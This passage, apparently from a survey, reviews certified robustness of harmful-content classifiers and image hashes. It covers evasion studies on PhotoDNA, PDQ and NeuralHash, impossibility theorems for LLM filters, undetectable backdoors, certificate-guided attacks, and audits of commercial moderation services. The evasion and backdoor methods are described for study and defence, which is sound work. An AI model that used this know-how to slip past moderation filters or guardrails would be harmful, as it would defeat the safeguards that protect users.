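The two evasion studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Both measure distortion as a typical change per pixel, on a scale where black to white is 1. At the highest distance limit Jain and colleagues tried for PDQ, only 73% of pictures evaded it with a distortion of 0.1 or less. The number of queries probably explains much of the remaining difference between their PDQ results.

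Whether millions of queries are realistic depends on where the program runs. Jain and colleagues studied client-side scanning, in which a user's own device checks pictures before encrypting them. Someone who has the program can run it as often as they like. A cap of 5,000 is more plausible when the program runs on a company's server, although users might not see the codes in that case.

Madden and colleagues also assumed that the programs' workings stay secret. That assumption is less safe now, because *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) mathematically describes a function whose outputs were identical to PhotoDNA's on a large set of test pictures.

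Their general conclusion that the systems are robust is hard to reconcile with the 92% evasion rate for PhotoDNA, the most widely used of the three. Even the 1% rate for PDQ depends on a strict definition of success, which required an altered picture's hash to differ from the original's in more than 30% of its digits, or at least 77. At the recommended limit of 31, changing 32 digits would be enough to avoid a match. Jain and colleagues used limits of 70 to 90, so their evasions would also have worked at 31.

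Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel studied how often different pictures match by accident. After computing about 65,000 NeuralHash codes, they found several pairs of different faces with identical codes. If the codes were random 96-bit numbers, finding one identical pair would typically take about 280 trillion codes. The search counted a match between any two pictures, and 65,000 pictures form about 2.1 billion pairs. Finding a match among any of these pairs is far easier than matching one chosen picture, which Madden and colleagues never managed.

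Accidental matches still matter at scale. If a platform compared a billion photographs of faces with a million listed codes, and one pair in 2.1 billion collided, it would get about 470,000 false matches. Celebrity portraits are unusually alike, so the rate for ordinary uploads could be much lower, and Apple's plan required several matches before anyone reviewed an account. Apple estimated in 2021 that it would wrongly flag less than one account in a trillion per year. But it has reproduced the collisions, and they make that estimate hard to accept without independent tests.

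Collision rates depend heavily on the kind of picture. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reported two pairs of exact natural collisions in ImageNet, a varied collection of over a million photographs, although Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later said they were the first to show such collisions in NeuralHash. The rate per pair in ImageNet is far lower than among faces. Jain and colleagues removed pictures with faces from their data for privacy reasons, so their false-positive rates exclude a category where collisions seem especially common.

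### Changes and pictures outside the guarantee

A limit on each pixel's change excludes many simple edits. Cropping one column of pixels from the left of a picture shifts everything sideways, so a pixel at a sharp edge between black and white can change by 255 steps, although the certificate allows only eight. Rotation has the same effect, and a logo or caption changes a few pixels by a large amount. Sun and colleagues state that their certificate doesn't cover such transformations, which they test only by experiment.

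Yang and colleagues also rely on experiments for these edits. In the test with explicit pictures and faces, the CertPHash network certified for every explicit picture at 8/255 had a ROC-AUC of only 0.76 for mirrored copies and 0.72 for copies turned upside down. An operator could add the codes of mirrored and upside-down copies to the list, but can't do this for every possible crop, angle and caption.

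No certificate of this kind applies to newly made material, because its code isn't on any list. A new photograph or AI-generated picture of abuse has to go to a person or to a classifier that judges what the picture shows. The certificate also depends on the list containing the right pictures, which requires a separate proof.

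## What does a valid certificate leave unproved?

Whether a certified answer is right depends on things outside the proof, such as who drew the region and what hardware runs the network.

### A wrong answer can have a certificate

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) state the basic problem as a theorem in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. A certificate may protect a correct or an incorrect answer, so its existence doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the input. The certificate only measures how far the input is from the nearest one that gets a different answer. If the classifier already passes a harmful post as harmless, the certificate may be measuring the distance to a version it would classify correctly.

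If a classifier ignores its input and always returns the same class with 75% of the vote, the smoothing formula R = σ Φ⁻¹(p) gives every input a certified radius of about 0.67σ, although the classifier has learned nothing. Markov and colleagues report a more realistic fault in early versions of OpenAI's moderation classifier, which labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. A certificate around that phrase would have guaranteed that the classifier also flagged similar harmless wordings.

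A valid certificate does not prove that the classifier's label is correct. Certified accuracy avoids this problem on a test set, where the correct labels are known, but a new post has no known correct label. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) obtained valid certificates for altered images that the classifier mislabelled, often with larger radii than the unaltered images received.

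Certificates can still help an operator decide which posts to review first. Suppose, with invented figures, that one post in 1,000 is an attempt at evasion, and that the verifier certifies 80% of ordinary posts but only 40% of these attempts. About 3 in 1,000 uncertified posts would then be attempts at evasion, compared with 0.5 in 1,000 certified posts. Even if the operator reviewed uncertified posts first, nearly all of them would be ordinary.

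Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates might rank risk, but they call this a heuristic with no theoretical backing. They would also restrict access to certificates because attackers can use them as a guide. In their view, an operator can reliably learn from current methods only that an input has no certificate. That is useful only if most inputs have one. The character-edit method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues certified about 14% of news texts against two edits, so about six in seven texts would carry the same warning.

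Cullen and colleagues argue that partial protection may not be better than none, because people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other safeguards. This is plausible, but they support it by comparing certificates with privacy guarantees, and offer no evidence about how operators of certified classifiers behave.

### One word can reverse the meaning

"Never hit your children" is harmless advice, while "Always hit your children" encourages violence. If a verifier certifies that replacing any one word of the first sentence won't change the classifier's answer, then the classifier gives both sentences the same answer and is wrong about one of them. Such pairs are easy to find. *XSTest* (2023), a set of test prompts for language models, includes 200 unsafe prompts made by minimally editing safe ones. One edit changes "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, to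 "kill a person".

A useful classifier can't have a certificate for every text, even against one-word edits. A writer can turn any text into any other by inserting, deleting or replacing one word at a time. If every text had a certificate against one such edit, the answer could never change along the way, so the classifier would have to give every text the same answer. Ideally, the uncertified texts are those where one word really does determine whether the content is harmful.

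Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, used handwritten digits to show that a network can keep its original answer, as a valid certificate requires, when the answer should change. They tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% even if every pixel changed by up to 40% of the range from black to white. Then they looked for changes within this limit that would make people see a different digit. The network's answer matched that of human judges on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand.

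A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would place every harmful text closer to all other harmful texts than to any harmless one, and likewise for harmless texts. With one labelled example of each kind, any new text could then be classified correctly by giving it the label of the closer example.

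The same tradeoff appears in language. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, studied networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another. When they trained BERT with a certified method that makes its output less sensitive to synonym swaps, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%. But the success rate of attacks that replaced one word with its antonym, which usually changed the correct answer, rose from 56% to 63%. They also tried toxicity detection, but left it out of the results because edits that changed the correct label already fooled the available models almost every time.

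Training can reduce both kinds of error. Chen, Ji and Evans trained BERT to treat synonyms as close to the original and antonyms as far from it. Antonym attacks then succeeded 34% of the time and synonym attacks 26%. Both rates are lower than with ordinary training, but they are test results, not guarantees. A developer can also make the region smaller by permitting only replacements that people have checked in that particular sentence, since "competition" can replace "race" in some sentences but not in "the whole race of human kind". The certificate then covers fewer evasions but is less likely to guarantee a mistake.

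### Who decides what is harmful?

Anyone who checks such replacements needs a definition of harm. Markov and colleagues found that some labelling decisions were subjective because annotators came from different social and cultural backgrounds. OpenAI wrote detailed instructions and held regular meetings about ambiguous cases, but errors remained. It periodically trained models on half the data and used them to check the labels in the other half. If auditors found that more than 30% of a sample of the disputed labels were wrong, annotators reviewed all the disputed examples again.

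A verifier takes the labels as given, so it can't detect labeling errors. Hiring more annotators removes only some of these errors. Suppose three annotators each mislabel 10% of posts and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority label is wrong for 2.8% of posts. If all three misread the same posts because they share a background, it is still wrong for 10%.

A classifier may also lack the context it needs to judge a message. Under OpenAI's rules, a derogatory statement about a group is hateful, but quoting someone else's statement in order to comment on it is not. If the comment is in another message and the classifier receives only the quoted words, the input x is the same in both cases, so a single score f(x) can't be right for both. The developer can give the classifier the surrounding conversation, but must then decide which conversations belong in the region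 R and which claims about context the classifier should treat as true.

Laws also vary from place to place. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany but protected speech in the United States. OpenAI's categories include sexual content depicting acts that could be illegal in real life, and according to a footnote, this mostly follows US law. A certificate based on these categories would not show that a service complies with the law elsewhere.

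A specification that depends only on the text can't account for the speaker's purpose, the audience or the country. It also has to either leave out cases on which reasonable annotators disagree or settle them by decree. The best response is to specify less, by limiting R to posts that nearly all annotators consider harmful under a named policy, whatever the context. If such posts made up 70% of what a platform wanted to remove and the verifier certified 80% of them, the guarantee would cover 56% of the total. This coverage is modest, but outsiders could examine R and dispute its contents, which is much harder when the definition exists only in a network's parameters.

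### The program that runs is not the one in the proof

Rounding can change the result of even a short sum. In single precision, a common format with 32 bits per number, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, because the computer can't store 2^24 + 1 and rounds it to 2^24. Double precision gives 1. The order matters too, since 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 even in single precision. A network adds thousands of numbers, and the order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once.

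Szász and colleagues distinguish between theoretical soundness, which concerns a network computed with exact numbers, and practical soundness, which concerns the network as deployed. To test practical soundness, they built digit classifiers designed to behave differently in different environments. One was 98% accurate when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but 0.1% accurate when it handled one at a time.

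The researchers then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on these networks. All ten missed a hidden behaviour that a change of precision would trigger. All ten also missed the hardest of three behaviours that depended on the order of addition, although this one never appeared in the environments they tried. The verifiers included β-CROWN, part of the α,β-CROWN program that Yang and colleagues used to certify their image hashes.

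An ordinary network has no such hidden mechanism, so rounding usually changes its scores very little. A developer can allow for this by requiring a margin between the lower bound and the threshold. If rounding can change a score by at most 0.001, a lower bound of 0.55 still proves that the deployed score is above a threshold of 0.5, but a bound of 0.5004 doesn't.

Proving that rounding can't change the score by more than 0.001 is harder. Bound propagation is practically sound if the deployed program always performs its operations in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the worst one, which Szász and colleagues suspect is an NP-hard problem. As an alternative, they mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit.

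Even a proof about the deployed network covers only one step of moderation. Before the classifier runs, other software may extract text from a picture or shorten a long post, and a moderator may later reverse the decision. Suppose the extraction works for 95% of harmful posts, the verifier certifies 62%, and moderators would uphold a correct decision on 90%. If the failures are independent, multiplying these figures shows that 53% of harmful posts get through every step correctly. If the failures all affect different posts, only 47% do. The 95% and 90% are measured, not proved, so even the 47% is not a guarantee.

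A developer can include simple preparation steps, such as converting text to lower case, in the function that the verifier checks, but cannot include a moderator's judgement. Cullen and colleagues recommend studying certificates as one part of an organisation's security, alongside fixed rules, other screening programs and human operators.

### Does theory rule out a reliable filter?

A certificate for a bounded region is compatible with most of the theorems that appear to show that no filter can work, because those theorems concern filtering in general.

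Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, begin with Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether that program has a given kind of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. A filter therefore can't recognise all malicious code. But the theorem assumes unlimited memory and inputs of any length, so the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't technically apply to real computers. It also doesn't rule out a bounded certificate, because the 95 trillion versions of a 20-word sentence are a finite set and a computer could in principle run the classifier on each of them.

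Their second theorem does cover texts of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

- The language model can apply any reversible transformation to its output.
- The user may know how to reverse the transformation, while the filter doesn't know which one it was.
- A transformed version of a prohibited output is itself prohibited for a user who can reverse it.

A filter on outputs must permit everything or prohibit everything. Suppose there are four possible outputs, A, B, C and D, and only D is prohibited. Any of the other three could be a transformed version of D, so the filter can't safely permit any of them.

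The third assumption is the demanding one because it makes a text's harm depend on what the reader knows. A certificate for listed rewordings of a post doesn't need this assumption, but it provides no protection against disguised outputs. Glukhov and colleagues add that users can collect permitted answers in separate conversations and combine them into something prohibited. A classifier that judges each answer separately can't prevent this, even with a valid certificate for every answer.

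*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that run much faster than the language model they protect. Its main theorem assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. One kind requires squaring a number repeatedly and keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two primes. With n = 77, starting from 2 and squaring ten times gives 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can replace the exponent 2^10 with 4, its remainder after division by 6 × 10, and get 2^4 = 16 at once. If the primes are very large, only the person who chose them can use this shortcut.

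Using such puzzles, Ball and colleagues construct a language model and a source of harmful prompts that no fast filter can distinguish from innocent ones, because the model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't. The theorem also requires the source of innocent prompts to be varied, and the filter to let nearly all of them through. It proves only that such a model exists, not that ordinary models behave this way, and the researchers concede that theirs may be contrived. They point out that contrived weaknesses have been exploited in practice before, as in the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

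Other versions of the theorem apply to slower filters but need stronger assumptions about the model. If the model shares a secret key with malicious users, even a filter that runs for much longer than the model can fail. For filters on outputs, the proof constructs a model together with a standard of harm that no efficient filter can apply. This result is further from practice, because real moderators don't use a standard designed to be impossible for them to compute.

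The main theorem is compatible with a bounded certificate but limits what such a certificate can cover. Suppose a certificate proves that a fast filter flags every prompt in R, and the filter passes 97% of innocent prompts. If the filter can't distinguish the disguised prompts from innocent ones, it flags only about 3% of the disguised ones too. Since it flags everything in R, the certificate is still true, but R can contain at most about 3% of the disguised prompts.

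In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a dishonest supplier can give a customer a classifier with a hidden backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key reverse the answer to any input by changing the input slightly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one. For two types of network with a single hidden layer, this is true even if the customer can see every parameter. Another construction works for any classifier, but the researchers don't claim that it would go undetected if someone inspected the network.

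Suppose a fast, sound verifier could certify the honest network against changes as large as the backdoor needs. It could not certify the backdoored network, which has a counterexample near every input, so the customer could detect the backdoor by comparing the verifier's results on the two networks. That contradicts the theorem, so the verifier must almost always fail to certify the honest network too, however robust that network is.

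The theorem limits which networks a fast verifier can certify. It doesn't apply to slow verifiers that check every possibility, and it doesn't invalidate certificates. If a sound verifier certifies a region, no backdoor can change the answer within it. But the verifier must be sound for the deployed network, and none of the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested were.

Randomised smoothing can remove some backdoors without finding them, because it replaces the suspect classifier's single answer with a vote over its answers to noisy copies of the input. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works when the noise is much larger than the change the backdoor needs. A supplier who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs larger changes, and adding more noise to counter it makes the classifier less accurate.

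## How much does an attacker gain from published weaknesses?

Publishing a weakness helps an attacker only if it reveals something they didn't know and couldn't easily have found by trying. Developers can publish anything from an admission that their classifier makes mistakes to the classifier itself. The attacker's gain also depends on whether they have black-box or white-box access.

### From an admission to the whole classifier

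| What the developer publishes | Gain with black-box access | Gain with white-box access |
|---|---|---|
| That failures exist | Almost none | None |
| Failure rates by category | A few dozen queries saved per category | Little, since anyone with a copy can measure the rates |
| Certificates for individual inputs | Knowledge of which changes are pointless | Some computing time saved |
| Working counterexamples | Content that passes immediately | The time and skill needed to find them |
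| The classifier itself | Unlimited private testing | None |

Every classifier fails sometimes, so an attacker learns very little from an admission that one does. Published failure rates are slightly more useful. Suppose evasion succeeds 2% of the time in one category and 20% of the time in another. After 30 attempts in each, an attacker can expect about 0.6 successes in the first and six in the second, which is usually enough to tell them apart. Publishing the rates saves the attacker those 60 attempts. This matters to someone who risks losing an account with each failure, but a person who wants to post a threat gains nothing from learning that the filter is weaker on self-harm. Attackers would gain more from failure rates broken down by something writers can change freely than from rates for each type of harm.

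A list of certificates also shows which inputs have none. In the earlier example of certified accuracy, the verifier certified 620 of 900 flagged posts, and testers found evasions for 150 of the other 280. An attacker who picks a flagged post at random has a 17% chance of picking one with a known evasion. An attacker who knows which posts are certified can skip them, which raises the chance to 54%. This only helps attackers who don't mind which post they get through.

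A working counterexample saves an attacker the whole search, and they can copy it without understanding why it works. Several counterexamples together may also reveal a pattern that applies to new content. A copy of the classifier itself helps even more if the attacker previously had only black-box access, because they can test it privately without a query limit and without leaving a trace on the operator's server.

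### Certificates as an aid to attack

*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on certificates. It compares an attack that uses certificates, designed for the study, with attacks that don't. According to the paper's summary, the new attack found the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was more than 10% smaller. Smaller changes are harder for people or detection programs to notice.

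The table compares the new attack with a standard one on classifiers protected by randomised smoothing, at the lower of two noise levels. Size is the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes. The 74% is not an increase in successful attacks.

| Images | Success rate with certificates | Success rate of standard attack | Median size with certificates | Median size of standard attack |
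|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 |
| Small pictures of objects (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 |

The attack that used certificates succeeded slightly less often on the first two collections and much less often on ImageNet. However, it made smaller changes and was about four to eleven times faster in these three tests.

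The ImageNet sizes exaggerate the first advantage. Each median covers only the images on which that attack succeeded, so the standard attack's median includes images on which the other attack may have failed. A fairer comparison divides the size of each change by the image's certified radius. On that measure, the other attack's changes were about 27% smaller than the standard attack's, rather than 44%. At the higher noise level, the difference falls from 58% to about 11%.

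For the smoothed classifiers, Cullen and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the noise level and could calculate how the output responds to changes in the input. Someone with that much access can usually work out the certificates without the developer. The experiments therefore show that certificates are useful to an attacker, but they don't measure how much publishing them adds. Publication probably adds most when a service that previously returned only a verdict starts to return a certified radius with it, a case the experiments didn't test.

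Cullen and colleagues conclude that developers should keep certificates confidential, along with the class scores, which others can use to reconstruct them. In randomised smoothing, for example, anyone who knows that the noise level is 0.5 and sees that 90% of the votes agree can calculate the certified radius as 0.64, so hiding the radius doesn't help if the vote share is shown. They recommend releasing only the predicted class, but leave testing this precaution to future work and acknowledge that a determined attacker could train an imitation of the classifier. They published their own attack, citing a consensus in computer security that responsible disclosure of attacks improves security.

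All of these tests used standard image collections, so any conclusion about harmful content is an inference. That inference is most plausible for image matching, where a smaller change preserves more of the picture. People who evade text filters have less need for the smallest change, because they need readers to understand the post, and replacing three words may work as well as replacing two. For text, saving time would probably help them more than making a smaller change.

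Cullen and colleagues go further in their 2025 position paper, saying that using certificates at all may compromise security, because an attacker who sees them has more information than one who faces an uncertified model. But certified training can make a classifier harder to fool, as it did for the image hashes of Yang and colleagues. A fair test would compare the same certified classifier with its certificates public and with them secret.

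### Are counterexamples in the last layer sensitive?

Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the weaknesses they found in guardrail classifiers might inform attackers with white-box access. They consider direct exploitation difficult because nobody can turn their counterexamples, which are points in the network's last layer, back into text. They still recommend treating the results for each deployed model as sensitive.

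The claim about text holds for the corners of boxes but is too strong for points that come from real prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of tests on six language models without finding two prompts that produced the same vector. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends their uniqueness proof to a model's next-token probabilities, and cites experiments in which researchers could often recover a prompt from those probabilities. Those experiments are only partly relevant to guardrail classifiers, which normally return one score instead of a probability for every token.

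An attacker would have little use for the corner. Anyone with white-box access can calculate it from the weights and the limits of the box, while someone with only black-box access can't enter a vector directly into the last layer. Publishing the corner together with the box reveals the sign of each weight, but this is useful only to someone who also has the rest of the network.

The recommended secrecy is hard to justify for the formal results. Every check returned SAT, so an attacker can't use the answers to choose a target. The ordinary test results are more sensitive because the paper's appendix includes two harmful exchanges that got past the classifiers. Unlike the box corners in the formal results, these exchanges are text that anyone can read and copy.

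Printing the counterexamples probably did no harm because the researchers had trained the three classifiers for the study. The code and test records are also public, so others could easily repeat the work. For a guardrail protecting a real service, the same appendix would be a list of working counterexamples. The advice to withhold is therefore sound for harmful texts that the classifier misses, but a developer could publish the SAT and UNSAT answers with little risk.

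### How long can a classifier stay secret?

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Users can quickly replace a leaked key without changing the rest of the system. A classifier normally has no equivalent of a key, because its mistakes depend on all its parameters and changing them means retraining. A certificate meets Kerckhoffs's standard within the region it covers, because the proof doesn't depend on secrecy. Outside that region, an operator who relies on secrecy needs to know how quickly attackers can learn what they need.

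Earlier research had assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the classifier. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) considers an attacker who knows one input that the classifier accepts and one that it rejects, and can test others. The attacker only needs to find an accepted input that serves their purpose almost as well as the best one would, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole classifier. The paper gives efficient ways to do this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, and demonstrates them on spam data.

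"Efficient" means that the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For example, suppose an attacker wants to find a hidden cutoff on a single number. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining range, so 20 answers narrow it to about a millionth of its original width. If the attacker needed one such search for each of 1,000 features, 20,000 queries would be enough. By comparison, checking every combination of 1,000 yes-or-no features would take 2^1000 queries.

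The general problem is hard, but other researchers later found an efficient approximate solution for classifiers in which one class forms a convex region. The convex classifiers of Pfrommer and colleagues have this property if they don't use a feature map. Their certificates remain valid, but secrecy may offer little protection beyond the certified radius. These results don't carry over directly to a transformer that classifies text, because its score is not a simple sum and a writer can't change a word by a tiny amount. They therefore give neither the attacker nor the operator of such a model a mathematical guarantee.

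Secrets can also come out in other ways. Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel published a mathematical description of PhotoDNA 17 years after Microsoft and Farid developed it. In Germany, a public campaign collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of the company SCHUFA. Even if a classifier's operator limits each account to a few hundred queries, people who share their results can learn much more than any of them could alone.

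The legal scholar Peter Swire asked in 2004 when disclosure improves security. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) summarises his contrast between open-source software and military defences. Software flaws are hard to keep secret, and programmers who learn of them can repair the code. An army would learn little from outsiders by publishing the location of its land mines. A moderation service resembles software in that outsiders can test it repeatedly, which would be dangerous with a minefield, and they often find flaws that the developer missed.

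### When hiding a classifier makes it less accurate

Secrecy can also harm the operator. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a firm, such as a bank, that approves or refuses applicants who can change their features at a cost. Approval is worth two units more to an applicant than refusal, so an applicant will spend up to two units to get it. If the firm publishes its classifier, applicants respond to the real rule. If it doesn't, they estimate the rule from examples and respond to the estimate. The price of opacity is

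error rate when applicants respond to their estimate − error rate when they respond to the real rule.

Suppose each applicant has a number, x, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Applicants at 0 or above are qualified. Raising x by one takes one unit of effort, and each applicant can put in at most two units. The firm expects applicants to raise x, so it sets the cutoff at 2, which every qualified applicant can reach and no unqualified applicant can. If the cutoff is public, the firm makes no mistakes.

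The firm would lose nothing by publishing the cutoff. If it keeps the cutoff secret and applicants believe it is slightly below 2, every qualified applicant who starts below 2 ends up just short. These applicants make up 47.7% of the population, so the price of opacity is 0.477. If applicants instead believe the cutoff is 2.1, only qualified applicants who start below 0.1 give up, and the price of opacity is 0.04.

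This firm had already allowed for gaming, but the operator of a harmful-content classifier may not have. In the same model, suppose inputs below 0 are harmful and the operator sets the cutoff at 0. If the cutoff is public, every harmful input from −2 upwards can get through, so the error rate is 47.7%. If it is secret and evaders believe it is slightly below 0, they all fall short and the error rate is zero. If they believe it is 0.1, the error rate is 47.1%. Secrecy can therefore protect this classifier completely or hardly at all, depending on what evaders guess. An evader who can see that an attempt failed can guess higher next time.

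Ghalme and colleagues also prove a condition under which openness is always better. Let q be the share of users whose result depends on whether the rule is public, and let e be the error rate when it is. They show that all the users in q are accepted under the public rule and refused under the secret one. Some of these refusals correct mistakes, but they can't correct more mistakes than the public rule made. The price of opacity is therefore at least

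q − 2e.

If e is 3% and q is 10%, secrecy adds at least four percentage points to the error rate. If the public rule is easy to game, as in the second example, e is too large for the condition to hold. The theorem therefore supports openness only for a classifier that already withstands gaming by evaders who can see it.

In a simulation with the same bell curve and costs, the price was about 0.5 when applicants learned from very few examples and still about 0.3 when they had about 100. Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a lending website, and found that secrecy lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points when applicants saw few examples and by about four when they saw 4,096. In another experiment, which used a mixture of two bell curves, the price was negative, meaning that secrecy helped.

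These error rates count every mistake equally, which suits moderation poorly because harmful inputs are so rare that missing all of them barely changes the total. Publishing the rules could reduce total errors even if every evader got through, because harmless users would learn how to avoid wrongful removals. An operator who considers a missed threat much worse than a wrongly removed joke therefore can't rely on the price of opacity alone.

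### Who can use a finding, and for how long

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it. The size of this group depends on what researchers publish. A theoretical insight mainly helps experts who had nearly found it themselves, while working code helps people with much less skill. By the same reasoning, publishing a text that evades the classifier helps the most people, because anyone can copy it, while publishing a point in the network's last layer helps very few.

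Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication worsens security in a significant share of AI research, and more often than in computer security. Developers can often patch software within weeks and distribute the patch automatically. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits that are harder to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. Flaws in a hosted classifier are more like software flaws, because the operator can update the classifier for everyone at once. However, a software patch usually removes the flaw completely, whereas a classifier retrained on a few counterexamples may still fail on similar ones.

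Releasing a detection program freely can also help attackers. The developers of Grover, a program that writes fake news articles, used their detector to filter out the articles it recognised. The remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained further on many of them. Anyone with a copy of a harmful-content classifier could filter material in the same way, and the operator might never see the results.

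A simple formula brings these considerations together:

extra evasions = N × (1 − r) × u × T.

Publishing a weakness leads to N × (1 − r) × u × T extra evasions. N is the number of people willing and able to use the weakness, r is the share of them who would have had it anyway, u is the number of times each person uses it per day, and T is the number of days between publication and repair. If N is 200, r is 25%, u is 2 and T is 14, publication leads to 4,200 extra evasions.

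Attackers' access to the classifier affects several of these numbers. Strict query limits slow rediscovery, which lowers r, so publication helps attackers more. Those limits do little to stop people from using an evasion that already works. If the classifier runs on users' own devices, skilled attackers can search as much as they like, so r is higher for them but may still be close to zero for everyone else. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, since there are usually many others with fewer resources.

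If the developer repairs the flaw before publication, T and the number of extra evasions are both zero, provided the repair works and reaches every copy. A company that hosts its own classifier can update every copy in a day. For a guardrail that thousands of companies have downloaded, T may stay above zero for years because some companies will never install the new version.

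## What do auditors and researchers gain from published weaknesses?

Outsiders who test harmful-content classifiers have repeatedly found errors that the operators' own figures didn't reveal, and their published tests let others look for the same errors elsewhere. There is much less evidence that publication leads to repairs, mainly because researchers rarely retest a classifier.

### Tests sorted by type of failure

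Researchers used to judge hate speech classifiers mostly by their average performance on a few collections of posts. An average doesn't show which kinds of post a classifier gets wrong, so *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides 3,728 short test cases sorted into 29 tests. Eighteen tests contain different kinds of hate, such as threats or hate phrased as a question, and the other 11 contain harmless text that resembles hate.

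The researchers chose the tests by reviewing earlier studies and interviewing 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that classifiers flag counter-speech, in which someone quotes or mentions a hateful statement to object to it. Five annotators checked every test case, and the researchers dropped any case on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

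They then ran the tests on Perspective and on SiftNinja, a commercial service from Two Hat. The table shows how often each was correct on four of the tests.

| Test | Right answer | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats against a group | Hateful | 100% | 4.5% |
| Hate expressed by negating something positive | Hateful | 96.4% | 2.9% |
| Negated hate ("No immigrant deserves to die") | Harmless | 3.8% | 96.2% |
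| Quoting hate in order to denounce it | Harmless | 15.6% | 79.8% |

Perspective caught nearly all the explicit hate but also flagged nearly every sentence that rejected it, so it was probably reacting to hostile words near the name of a group. SiftNinja flagged hardly anything, so it scored 96.2% on negated hate but missed more than 95% of the threats. An overall score would not show these differences.

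Because the tests are public, other researchers could extend and reuse them. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, and *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applied that suite to ChatGPT, which came out after the tests. However, Röttger and colleagues left out humour and other cases where people disagree about what is hateful, as well as posts that need context. A perfect score therefore wouldn't show that a classifier handles the hardest decisions well.

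### Audits of commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the recent audits, tested five commercial services with about five million queries between March and August 2024. The table shows the services' errors on two of the four data sets. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments with explicit hate, while the hate in ToxiGen, which Kezins and colleagues also used, is mostly implicit.

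| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

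One of these figures is probably wrong. The paper reports an accuracy of 70.3% for OpenAI on ToxiGen, where half the texts are hateful. If OpenAI flagged 5.6% of the harmless texts, that accuracy means it missed about 54% of the hateful ones, not 33.2%. If the 54% figure is right, OpenAI did no better than Amazon on implicit hate.

The audit also helps readers interpret Jigsaw's own figures. Jigsaw reported a ROC-AUC (here, the probability that a hateful text scores higher than a harmless one) of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on its own test data. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues also measured 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three data sets. Jigsaw's figure was accurate for the kind of data it came from, but it could have badly misled a customer with different users.

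Errors also varied between groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185. To measure the effect of single words, the researchers replaced terms for minorities with terms for majorities and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. Terms for gay people raised the score by 0.24 on average, which is enough to move a harmless sentence from 0.3 to above a threshold of 0.5.

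Two audits seem to disagree about OpenAI's classifier. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues found it the least biased of the five when they swapped words. Achara and Chhabra tested four services and found OpenAI's the least fair and Google's the fairest. The gaps were widest for comments about sexual orientation.

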